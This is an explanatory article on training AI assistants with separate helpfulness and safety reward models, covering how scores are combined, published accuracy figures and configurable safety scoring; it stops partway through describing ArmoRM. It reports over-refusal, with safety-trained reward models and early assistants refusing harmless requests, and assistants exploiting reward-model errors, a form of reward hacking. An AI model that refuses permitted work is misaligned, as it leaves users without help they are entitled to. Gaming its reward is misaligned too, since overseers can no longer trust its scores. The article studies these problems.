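# Separate helpfulness and safety reward models and how their scores are combined

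## What reward models are and why helpfulness and safety conflict

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train AI assistants. Some developers train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, with higher scores being better in both cases. Meta did this for Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did it for its reasoning model R1 in 2025. Training still requires a single number per response, so these developers also need a rule for combining the two scores. That rule affects how often the finished assistant refuses requests and how often it helps somebody do harm.

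### Training on human preferences

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a language model that can already hold a conversation, usually because the developer has trained it to imitate example answers. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one in each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model then stands in for these people, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "proxy". The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This process repeats with new prompts.

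The reward model is normally a language model too. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) took a copy of the chat model and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a number. They wanted the reward model to have the same knowledge as the chat model, since one with less knowledge might give high scores to made-up facts.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and an assistant trained hard against it will learn to exploit its errors. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic showed this by splitting their comparison data in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained an assistant against one reward model and used the other only as a check. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that,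 the model used for training kept giving the assistant higher scores than the other model did.

The usual defence is a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the trained model drifts from its starting point:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_0$. If the trained model is ten times more likely than the starting model to write the response, the logarithm is about 2.3, and a $\beta$ of 0.01 deducts 0.023 from the score.

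Developers disagree about how strong this penalty needs to be. Touvron and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for their larger ones. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, which took less than 0.1 off the score at the divergences they saw, and they suspected that they could have left the penalty out. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) reports that two recent training recipes, OLMo 3 and Magistral, do leave it out. But both recipes rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so they provide little evidence about training against a learned judge of helpfulness or safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using learned, preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because longer exposure could lead the model to exploit them.

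Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of two common algorithms for the update step. It compares each response's reward with a prediction from an extra network, the value model, and makes responses that score above the prediction more likely. It limits how much one update can change the trained model, and it subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token (a word or piece of a word). Wang and colleagues count four networks that PPO keeps in memory, and a second reward model would make five.

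*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the paper's experiments), subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), only a response's value relative to the other responses to that prompt matters. The KL penalty is a separate term.

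### What a score means

That suits the way developers train reward models, which is also by comparison within a prompt. The standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs that people have judged, with $y_c$ as the response they chose and $y_r$ as the one they rejected:

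$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives one response a 3 and another a 1. The difference is 2 and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the model predicts an 88% chance that a person prefers the first. The loss is 0.13 if the person did prefer the first and 2.13 if they preferred the second, in which case training pushes the scores towards the opposite order. The logit, $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is the inverse of the sigmoid, so the logit of 0.88 is about 2. Some reward models output their scores after a sigmoid, as numbers between 0 and 1, and developers then apply the logit to recover the original scores.

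Adding 100 to both scores makes them 103 and 101. The difference is still 2, so neither the prediction nor the loss changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, which are the only thing supervised. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt, even a different one for every prompt, leaves the loss and every ranking within a prompt unchanged. OpenAI encountered a simple version of this with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes shifting the reward model's scores before reinforcement learning so that human-written answers averaged zero. This sets one constant for the whole model, but not a constant for each prompt.

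The loss therefore gives no basis for ranking a 3 on a question about tax above a 1 on a question about bread. This matters little with one reward model, because rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent term lead to the same best model under a KL penalty, as Wang and colleagues recount, and GRPO subtracts any such term along with the group mean. With two reward models, the effect depends on how the scores are combined. Adding them with fixed weights only adds a constant for each prompt, which doesn't change the best model. But if the scores are multiplied, or the safety score is compared with a threshold, the outcome depends on constants that the loss never fixed.

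The constants probably vary less between prompts than the algebra allows, because one network scores every prompt. Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate responses on a seven-point scale and found that their reward models' scores tracked the ratings well, despite the pairwise training. A developer can also avoid the problem by training on absolute labels. DeepSeek's safety reward model learned from single responses marked "safe" or "unsafe", and that type of loss penalises a model for getting the overall level of its scores wrong.

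### Where the two scores disagree

Touvron and colleagues cite detailed instructions for making a bomb as an example of a response that could be considered helpful but breaks the safety guidelines. If a user asks for such instructions, a helpfulness reward model should rank them above a refusal, and a safety reward model should rank them below it. Both models are working correctly when they disagree in this way, so the rule that combines their scores has to determine which response ranks higher.

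A user might also ask how to kill a process that has frozen their computer. The request is harmless despite the word "kill". A good safety reward model would score an explanation and a refusal about equally, since both are safe, so the helpfulness score would determine which ranks higher. A poor one has learned to associate words like "kill" with refusals, so it scores the explanation lower.

| Request | Response | Helpfulness score | Careful safety score | Careless safety score |
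|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bomb | Full instructions | High | Low | Low |
| Make a bomb | Refusal | Low | High | High |
| Kill a frozen process | Explanation | High | High | Low |
| Kill a frozen process | Refusal | Low | High | High |

A reward model trained only for safety can easily end up favoring refusals, even for harmless requests. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, using the helpfulness part, the harmlessness part or both. One of their tests was XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The harmlessness-only models picked the right response 98.67% of the time when it was a refusal but only 5.76% of the time when it was an answer, compared with 50% for random choice.

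The habit extended beyond alarming words. On an easy set of ordinary instruction-following pairs, the harmlessness-only models chose the better response 17.83% of the time, compared with 87.39% for the helpfulness-only models. These GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models are tiny by current standards, and a larger network might well learn finer distinctions from the same data. Still, in earlier work with models of up to 52 billion parameters, Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other.

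Some of this comes from how Anthropic gathered the harmlessness data. Its workers tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and, at each turn, picked the *more* harmful of two responses. The data therefore showed what to avoid but hardly ever showed a skilful reply to a dangerous request. Bai and colleagues note that "I can't answer that" is probably enough to earn a very good score, and that learning to say it is easier than learning to be helpful. Their early assistants were too cautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed this.

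The bomb request and the frozen process therefore need different remedies. Better labelling cannot make bomb instructions both helpful and safe. The mistake about the frozen process is a defect in the safety reward model, and the more weight a combination rule gives to the safety score, the more that defect will affect the assistant.

### Two error rates

The over-refusal rate is the share of requests the assistant could have answered safely but refused. The unsafe-response rate is the share of responses that a human or automatic judge marks as unsafe, and testers usually measure it on requests written to draw out harmful responses. Because the two rates come from different sets of requests, a single average over both sets would mostly reflect how many requests of each type the tester included.

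Either rate is easy to make perfect on its own. An assistant that refuses everything has an unsafe-response rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%, while one that never refuses has an over-refusal rate of zero but will explain how to build a bomb. A claim that some training method cut harmful responses by half therefore means little without the change in refusals on harmless prompts. Developers also need some measure of helpfulness, because an assistant that answered every prompt with a remark about the weather would score zero on both rates.

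Giving harmful and harmless prompts separate rewards does not guarantee separate behaviour, because the same model learns from both. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment that used GRPO to train a small reasoning model this way. On harmless prompts, the reward was for helpfulness. On harmful prompts, it was, unusually, for harmful reasoning followed by a safe final answer, to teach the model to recover. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers there less helpful. Over-refusal also got worse, which the paper attributes partly to the single KL budget that covered both types of prompt.

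### A two-model pipeline, step by step

Details differ between developers, but the work goes roughly in this order:

1. Fine-tune a language model on example conversations until it can act as an assistant. Meta used 27,540 examples for Llama 2.
2. Collect judgements of responses, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and for safety.
3. Train a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model on them.
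4. Assemble the training prompts and mark the ones likely to draw an unsafe response.
5. Let the assistant write one or more responses to each prompt, and score them. Some pipelines run both reward models on every response. *DeepSeek-R1* describes assigning each prompt to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and using only that set's reward.
6. Turn the scores into one number per response, rescaling before or after the combination so that neither the safety score nor the KL penalty dominates by accident.
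7. Apply the KL penalty and update the assistant with PPO or GRPO. In its early rounds Meta used a simpler method, fine-tuning the assistant on the best-scoring response out of several.
8. Measure over-refusal, unsafe responses and helpfulness, then collect new judgements on the updated assistant's responses and go back to step 3. Meta produced five successive versions of Llama 2's chat model this way, gathering new comparisons every week, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike the ones it learned from.

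## Deciding between one reward model and two

Anyone training an assistant for both helpfulness and safety has two decisions to make that are easy to confuse: whether to collect separate judgements of helpfulness and safety, and whether to train separate reward models on them. In 2022, Anthropic collected separate judgements and trained one reward model on all of them. Meta also collected separate judgements for Llama 2 in 2023, but trained two reward models.

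Touvron and colleagues argue that a single reward model has to learn both to pick the better of two responses and to tell adversarial prompts, which may call for a refusal, from ordinary ones. They suspected that the tension between helping and refusing would interfere with training a single model, so they trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

Two models also give the developer more control over the balance between helpfulness and safety. A single reward model learns that balance from its training data, so changing it means retraining the model. With two, the developer can change the rule that combines the scores without retraining either model. This advantage would remain even if one model were as accurate as two, but most of the published evidence is about accuracy.

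### Llama 2's accuracy figures

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch of new judgements and counted how often each reward model scored the annotator's preferred response higher. Annotators also marked how strong their preference was, with "significantly better" as the strongest option.

| Test set | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
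| Meta safety, "significantly better" pairs | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Meta helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta helpfulness, "significantly better" pairs | 64.6% | 80.7% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

On Meta's own test sets, the safety reward model scores only 1.7 points higher than the helpfulness model on safety, and 7 points lower on helpfulness.

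The training data probably explains this. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons plus samples of its safety comparisons and of open-source data. Only a tenth of the safety model's data was about helpfulness. The table therefore compares a mixed model that leans towards helpfulness with a safety model that is close to a specialist. Read that way, the figures are fairly encouraging for training one model on mixed data. A clean test would need a third model of the same size, trained on all the data used to train the other two.

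Still, the 1.7 points understate what the safety model adds. In 47% of Meta's safety comparisons both responses were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe, so only 18% paired a safe response with an unsafe one. When annotators strongly preferred one response, the safety model got 5.7% of the pairs wrong and the helpfulness model got 10.1% wrong. Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on these pairs the most important for improving the assistant.

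In an appendix they plot the two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, against each other for responses in the safety test set. Some safe responses have a high safety score and a low helpfulness score, and some unsafe ones have the reverse. In their examples, a refusal to help somebody sell cars that don't run scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. An explanation of how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, including how they forged financial statements, scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness.

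Meta picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common such disagreements are. They also don't show that a single model would have done worse. A model trained on both kinds of judgement might well give the Ponzi explanation a sensible score. But the developer couldn't tell from a middling score whether the answer was dull and harmless or useful and slightly dangerous.

### Mixed training in small models

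Tanwar and Atanasova ran the comparison missing from Meta's table, though on much smaller models. They trained 54 reward models, using three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2 and three random seeds for each choice of training data. They tested each model on held-out comparisons of the kind it had trained on. The averages below weight the two specialist models equally, so the gaps are approximate.

| Starting model | Average of the two specialists | Mixed model | Gap in points |
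|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.47% | 64.42% | 6.05 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.52% | 68.54% | 3.98 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.14% | 73.17% | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.73% | 64.89% | 4.84 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.68% | 68.17% | 3.51 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.59% | 64.67% | 5.92 |

Mixing made all of these models less accurate. In the SmolLM2 family, the drop in accuracy shrinks from six points to one as the models grow. GPT-2 doesn't follow this pattern. Its large version has the biggest drop in the family, although its mixed runs also varied far more than any others.

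Tanwar and Atanasova put more emphasis on what they call behavioural retention, which is the mixed model's accuracy on the test items that at least one of the two specialists got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. It was high for simple behaviour, such as refusing offensive requests (0.87), and low on tests with deliberately misleading answers (about 0.24).

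These averages make mixing look worse than it is, partly because of chance. On a test of ordinary chat, all three types of model got about half the items right, and retention was 0.56. Retention would have been 0.49 even if the mixed model's successes had been unrelated to those of the specialists.

The other problem is that retention compares the mixed model with an imaginary judge who always knows which specialist to believe. XSTest, the set that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, shows how much this matters:

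| Training data | Right when the model should prefer a refusal | Right when it should prefer an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

One specialist nearly always scores the refusal higher and the other nearly always scores the answer higher, so one of them is right on almost every prompt. But neither specialist's scores distinguish prompts that should be refused from prompts that should be answered. Averaged over the two columns, each specialist is right about 52% of the time, and the mixed model 75%. Two specialists would beat the mixed model only with a rule that reliably picks the right one for each prompt.

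The low retention on misleading answers may not be much of a loss either. The harmlessness-only models beat the helpfulness-only models on these tests, by 74% to 23% in one case, and Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign of robustness against deceptive prompts. But the same harmlessness-only models usually chose the *worse* response on easy instruction-following pairs. A model that gives low scores to answers that look helpful will do well on a test where the answer that looks helpful is wrong, even if it can't detect deception. If so, the mixed model lost a bias that happened to help on these tests.

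### Conflict inside the network

The same paper looks for the cause of the interference in individual neurons, the small computing units that make up a network's layers. For each specialist, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data and set them to zero, a technique called ablation. This lowered the harmlessness-only models' scores on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points and slightly raised their scores on helpfulness tests. It lowered the helpfulness-only models' scores by 7 points on helpfulness and raised them by about 5 on harmlessness.

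About 50% of the neurons listed for at least one of the two specialist models were listed for both, compared with 30% for random picks from the same layers. Zeroing the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Zeroing the neurons on only one of the lists lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Some of that difference arises because a 50% overlap makes the shared group about twice as large as either unshared group.

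Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching to test whether the shared neurons have the same function for both objectives. They ran the mixed model but replaced the activations of its shared neurons with those from one specialist, then with those from the other. They scored each test +1 if both replacements moved the accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average over the harmlessness tests was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. So on safety, the two kinds of training seem to pull the same neurons in opposite directions. The average over the helpfulness tests was −0.04, which shows no clear pattern.

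This makes Meta's worry about a confused model more concrete. It also fits the finding that mixed models gave scores closer to zero, even when they ranked the responses correctly. But the largest network here has only 1.7 billion parameters, and ablation had hardly any effect on GPT-2 large, so the account doesn't hold equally well even among the small models.

### Larger models cope better with mixed data

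Four years earlier, Bai and colleagues had trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and varied the share of harmlessness comparisons from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They kept every mixture at 42,000 comparisons to isolate the effect of the proportions. Large models trained on a mixture did well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and were less sensitive to the exact proportions than small models were.

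In a second experiment they kept the data fixed and counted each harmlessness comparison more heavily in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed model may learn to identify the kind of prompt and score the response by the matching standard. Larger models would do this better because they are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, a large enough reward model learns the distinction that Meta handled by training two separate models.

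The difficulty comes from the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, not from training one model for two purposes. When Bai and colleagues mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data with comparisons of text summaries, which conflict with neither goal, their large models did as well on each subject as models trained on that subject alone.

Mixing did affect the scores, however. Reward models trained only on helpfulness predicted people's choices with well-calibrated probabilities, while those trained on the mixture were slightly under-confident, so people agreed with them a little more often than their scores implied. This resembles the weaker scores that Tanwar and Atanasova found. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor is harmless in an algorithm such as GRPO, which divides by their spread. In algorithms that don't, it makes the KL penalty relatively stronger.

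A developer can also detect an imbalance with a single reward model. Bai and colleagues traced an early assistant's excessive caution to over-training on harmlessness by plotting its scores separately for helpfulness prompts and for red-teaming prompts, which workers had written to provoke harm. Its responses to the red-teaming prompts scored near the top of the range found in the training data, while its responses to the helpfulness prompts were still in the ordinary range. However, the researchers had no direct way to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

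### Training an assistant each way

Developers care about how the finished assistant behaves, and accuracy on held-out comparisons is only a stand-in for that. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge the same pairs of responses twice, once with separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness and once with a single overall verdict that weighed the two. They then trained three small Llama-based assistants on each kind of data and compared each trained assistant with the one it started from.

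| Assistant | Helpfulness win rate, single verdict | Helpfulness win rate, separate verdicts | Harmlessness win rate, single verdict | Harmlessness win rate, separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

The assistants with separate verdicts won all six comparisons, five of them by between three and six points. But they differed from the others in their labels, in having two reward models instead of one, and in their training method. That method, Safe RLHF, treats harmlessness as a constraint and adjusts its weight during training. The safety model also had extra information, because its training used a label marking each response as harmful or harmless. Any of these differences could have produced the gain, so the experiment supports the combination but doesn't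 show how much the second reward model contributed.

Ji and colleagues also applied Safe RLHF to an older dataset, BeaverTails, which also has separate verdicts. The resulting assistants did worse on all six measures than assistants trained on the new dataset with a single verdict. For Alpaca2, the harmlessness win rate was 63.8% with BeaverTails and 88.6% with the new dataset. The choice of dataset evidently mattered more here than the choice between one reward model and two.

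A design halfway between the two uses a single network with several output layers, called heads, that each produce their own score. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *Pragma-VL* on a 7-billion-parameter image-and-text model. GPT-4o labelled each response with a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score and a pair of weights suited to the question. A reward model with one head, trained only to predict the weighted total, ranked 79.1% of the test pairs correctly. A model that first learned the two scores, then froze those heads and learned to combine their outputs, ranked 85.5% correctly. A model that learned the separate scores and the total together ranked 96.3% correctly.

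The gap is large, but the comparison favours the winning design. The total that all three models had to predict was a weighted sum of two scores, and the one-head model was not given those scores separately. The test labels also came from the same GPT-4o procedure, so the result shows how well each design reproduces GPT-4o's judgments, not people's. Even so, the winning design ranked 94.6% of pairs correctly for helpfulness and 92.6% for harmlessness while using one network for nearly all of the computation, so sharing a network evidently need not ruin either score. Some of the trouble with mixed reward models may come from combining two standards into a single number.

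### What developers did next

Developers have not settled on one approach. Anthropic kept to a single reward model for at least a while. *Constitutional AI* (2022) compares its new method with assistants trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, although workers collected the two kinds of data separately. DeepSeek trained two reward models for R1 in 2025.

Meta moved away from the Llama 2 design with Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one reward model covering different capabilities, which Meta used to choose the best of several responses for fine-tuning. Meta then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reward model, so there were no longer two scores to combine. Meta also moved some of the safety work outside the assistant. Ji and colleagues note that it introduced Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier that checks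 both the prompt and the response, alongside Llama 3.

More recent advice still favours separate scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends one reward model for helpfulness, another for safety and a set of fixed rules for formatting. Wen and colleagues recommend separate heads. But a textbook and a research prototype are weak evidence of how companies train the leading commercial assistants in 2026.

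### Costs

A second reward model mainly requires more memory. If it is a copy of a chat model with 70 billion parameters, as in Llama 2, it takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It adds comparatively little computing time, because a reward model processes a finished response in one pass, while the assistant has to generate it one token at a time, and the reward model is not trained further during reinforcement learning. If each prompt needs only one of the two scores, the developer can skip the other model for that prompt.

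With a fixed amount of memory, the choice may be between one large reward model and two smaller ones. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder for the assistant to exploit and better at learning both standards, which counts against splitting. Two heads on one network avoid most of the extra memory use, as does a single model whose input specifies which standard to apply.

Labelling costs depend on how a developer asks labellers to compare responses, and much less on how many models are trained on the comparisons. Anthropic paid for separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and used them all to train one model. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons for its two models. Asking labellers to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness for every pair, as Ji and colleagues did, takes about twice as many judgements as asking for one. A single overall judgement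 is cheaper, but it can't be split later if the developer decides to train two models.

Separate models can save maintenance work. If a developer changes its rules on medical advice, it can relabel the affected safety comparisons and retrain only the safety model. With a single model or a shared network, the same change could disturb the helpfulness scores, so the developer has to retest those too. However, having two models means keeping both up to date with fresh comparisons and maintaining two test sets. Retraining either model can also shift its scores, and then the developer has to recheck every weight and threshold in the rule that combines them.

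## Using one model that is told which standard to apply

A developer can also keep one network and tell it which standard to apply. One way is to put an instruction in the reward model's input, so that the same response gets one score under a helpfulness instruction and another under a safety instruction. Another is to give the network several heads and add a small network that sets how much each head counts for a given prompt.

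### An instruction in the input

InternLM2 is a family of open Chinese language models. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) presents a single conditional reward model as an alternative to Llama 2's two reward models. The developers wrote a different system prompt (text placed before the conversation) for each kind of preference, then trained the reward model on all their data with the matching prompt before each example. During PPO, they gave the matching prompt only to the reward model, each time it scored a response.

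The training data contained up to 2.4 million pairs from dialogue, article writing, poetry, summarisation, coding, mathematics and formatted output. The loss is a variant of the Bradley–Terry loss. If $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the preferred response winning, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\big(1 - 2\max(0,\, P - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)^{2}\,\log P$$

A pair the model ranks correctly with $P = 0.9$ adds 0.004 to this loss, compared with 0.105 to the ordinary one. A pair it ranks incorrectly, with $P = 0.3$, adds 1.20 to both. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong or only just gets right.

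A second term, with a weight of 0.02, keeps every score $r$ between −5 and 5:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}} = -\big(\log(r+5) + \log(5-r)\big)$$

The developers added the penalty so that they wouldn't have to retune PPO for each new version of the reward model. The penalty is lowest when the scores are centred on zero, so it has the useful side effect of weakly anchoring the scores for each prompt, which the ordinary loss doesn't do.

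To test the system prompts, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the same mixed data with and without them:

| Test set | Without system prompts | With system prompts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, base | 73.26% | 75.10% | 1.84 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online | 64.45% | 66.98% | 2.53 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 72.48% | 73.19% | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 68.25% | 75.37% | 7.12 |
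| Reddit replies | 69.24% | 75.76% | 6.52 |
| Steps in mathematical solutions | 72.11% | 77.18% | 5.07 |

The instruction helped in every case, but it helped least with the conflict it was meant to resolve, between helpfulness and harmlessness. The most likely explanation is that the model could already infer from the user's request which standard applied, as Bai and colleagues had suggested for their large mixed models.

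The finished assistants did better on most chat tests than they had before reinforcement learning. The 20-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, an English test of helpfulness, rose from 8.0% to 21.8%, but its accuracy on a test of following precise instructions fell from 48.7% to 42.2%. These changes reflect the whole reinforcement learning stage, not just the system prompts. The report's alignment tests don't include refusal or harm rates, so they can't show whether the conditional reward model improved the balance between helpfulness and safety.

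### A safety policy in the input

InternLM2's system prompts select one of several standards that the reward model learned in training. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, aimed for a model that can apply a safety policy it has never encountered. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) reads a conversation along with a list of categories, each with a written guideline. One configuration, for a game developer, allows blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. The score is the logit of the probability that the model gives to the word "safe" rather than "unsafe":

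$$s = \log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

The researchers trained CSRM from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 640,000 labelled conversations and 280,000 ranked pairs. Instead of collecting new human labels, they changed the policy for existing conversations. For each conversation, a language model generated one category that would make the response unsafe and one that would not. Adding or removing categories changed the correct label while the response stayed the same, so CSRM had to use the policy to predict the label correctly.

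Most of the ranked pairs also show the same response under two policies. A language model listed kinds of violation within a category, ordered them by severity and wrote guidelines that forbade more or fewer of them. The researchers kept a pair of guidelines only if they were statistically confident that a classifier using the stricter one would flag more than 95% of what it flagged using the looser one. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order for 85% of them.

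The loss has one part for the safe or unsafe label and one for the ranking. The ranking part should give a response a higher score under the lenient policy than under the strict one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{lenient}} - s_{\text{strict}} - m\big)$$

The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which must be a mistake, because that order would reward the model for getting stricter policies backwards. The margin $m$ sets how far apart the scores should be, and a value of zero worked best.

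On CoSApien, a test with unfamiliar policies, CSRM had an F1 score of 94.6%, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms. The untuned Llama model scored 81.4%, and CSRM trained without the invented categories scored about the same, 81.5%. But CoSApien has only 200 examples, and CSRM's lead over the untuned model was much smaller on DynaBench, another test of custom policies, at 75.8% to 73.4%.

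The model also doesn't follow its policy completely. Under the full policy, CSRM flagged 84.3% of responses that broke exactly one rule. Deleting that rule reduced the rate by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission reduced it by 70.8. A developer who wants to allow something has to say so in the policy, because CSRM still applies much of what it learned about harm in training.

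### Training assistants with a configurable score

Jiang and colleagues used CSRM to train a small assistant, Mistral-7B-Instruct, for each of several deployments, such as film production and a public prosecutor's office. CSRM scores only safety, so they multiplied its score by that of a separate helpfulness reward model, which, unlike CSRM, is not configurable.

They compared CSRM with LlamaGuard-3, a guard model, and with the untuned Llama model given the same policy. They also tried training with reward distillation, which learns from a fixed set of responses, and with REINFORCE++, which scores new responses throughout training. The figures below are averages over five deployments, with safety on a scale from 0 to 1.

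| Source of the safety score | Distillation: safety | Distillation: helpfulness | REINFORCE++: safety | REINFORCE++: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 | 0.70 | 4.83 | 0.73 | 4.44 |
| Untuned Llama | 0.87 | 4.12 | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| CSRM | 0.88 | 4.30 | 0.81 | 4.80 |

Distillation with CSRM made the assistant slightly better than the untuned Llama on both helpfulness and safety. REINFORCE++ with CSRM made it much more helpful but less safe, and its shortfall from a perfect safety score roughly doubled, from 0.10 to 0.19.

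The paper ranks the methods by the product of safety and helpfulness, and CSRM wins all ten comparisons on that measure. But the product can't fall below zero, so a dangerous answer scores no lower than a worthless one. A developer who worries more about harm could reasonably prefer the untuned Llama's result.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the extra helpfulness to less over-refusal. This fits the examples they print, but they don't report refusal rates for the trained assistants. They tested CSRM itself on XSTest and OR-Bench, a similar set of prompts, by putting "Sure" in front of each prompt and having CSRM classify the result as if it were a response. CSRM had the highest F1 of the models tested on both, at 94.1% and 83.1%. This shows that CSRM can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but not how often an assistant trained with it refuses.

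### Several heads and a gating network

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 heads, and trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, they took an existing Llama-3 8B reward model, removed its final layer and froze the rest. They then fitted a new layer with 19 outputs to ratings from eight datasets, after rescaling every rating to run from 0 to 1. Each head $h_i$ learned to predict one kind of rating by minimising the squared error:

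$$\min \sum_i \big(h_i(x,y) - \text{rating}_i\big)^2$$

No response had all 19 ratings, so the sum for each response included only the ratings it had. Five heads were trained on the HelpSteer dataset's ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Only one head scored safety, and it was trained on 30,000 responses labeled safe or unsafe.

In the second stage, they froze the heads too and trained a gating network, which reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum

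$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(h_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, h_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big)$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the weight of head $i$ for prompt $x$. The subtraction corrects for the tendency of most heads to give higher scores to longer answers. The researchers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. They trained the gating network on ten sets of preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

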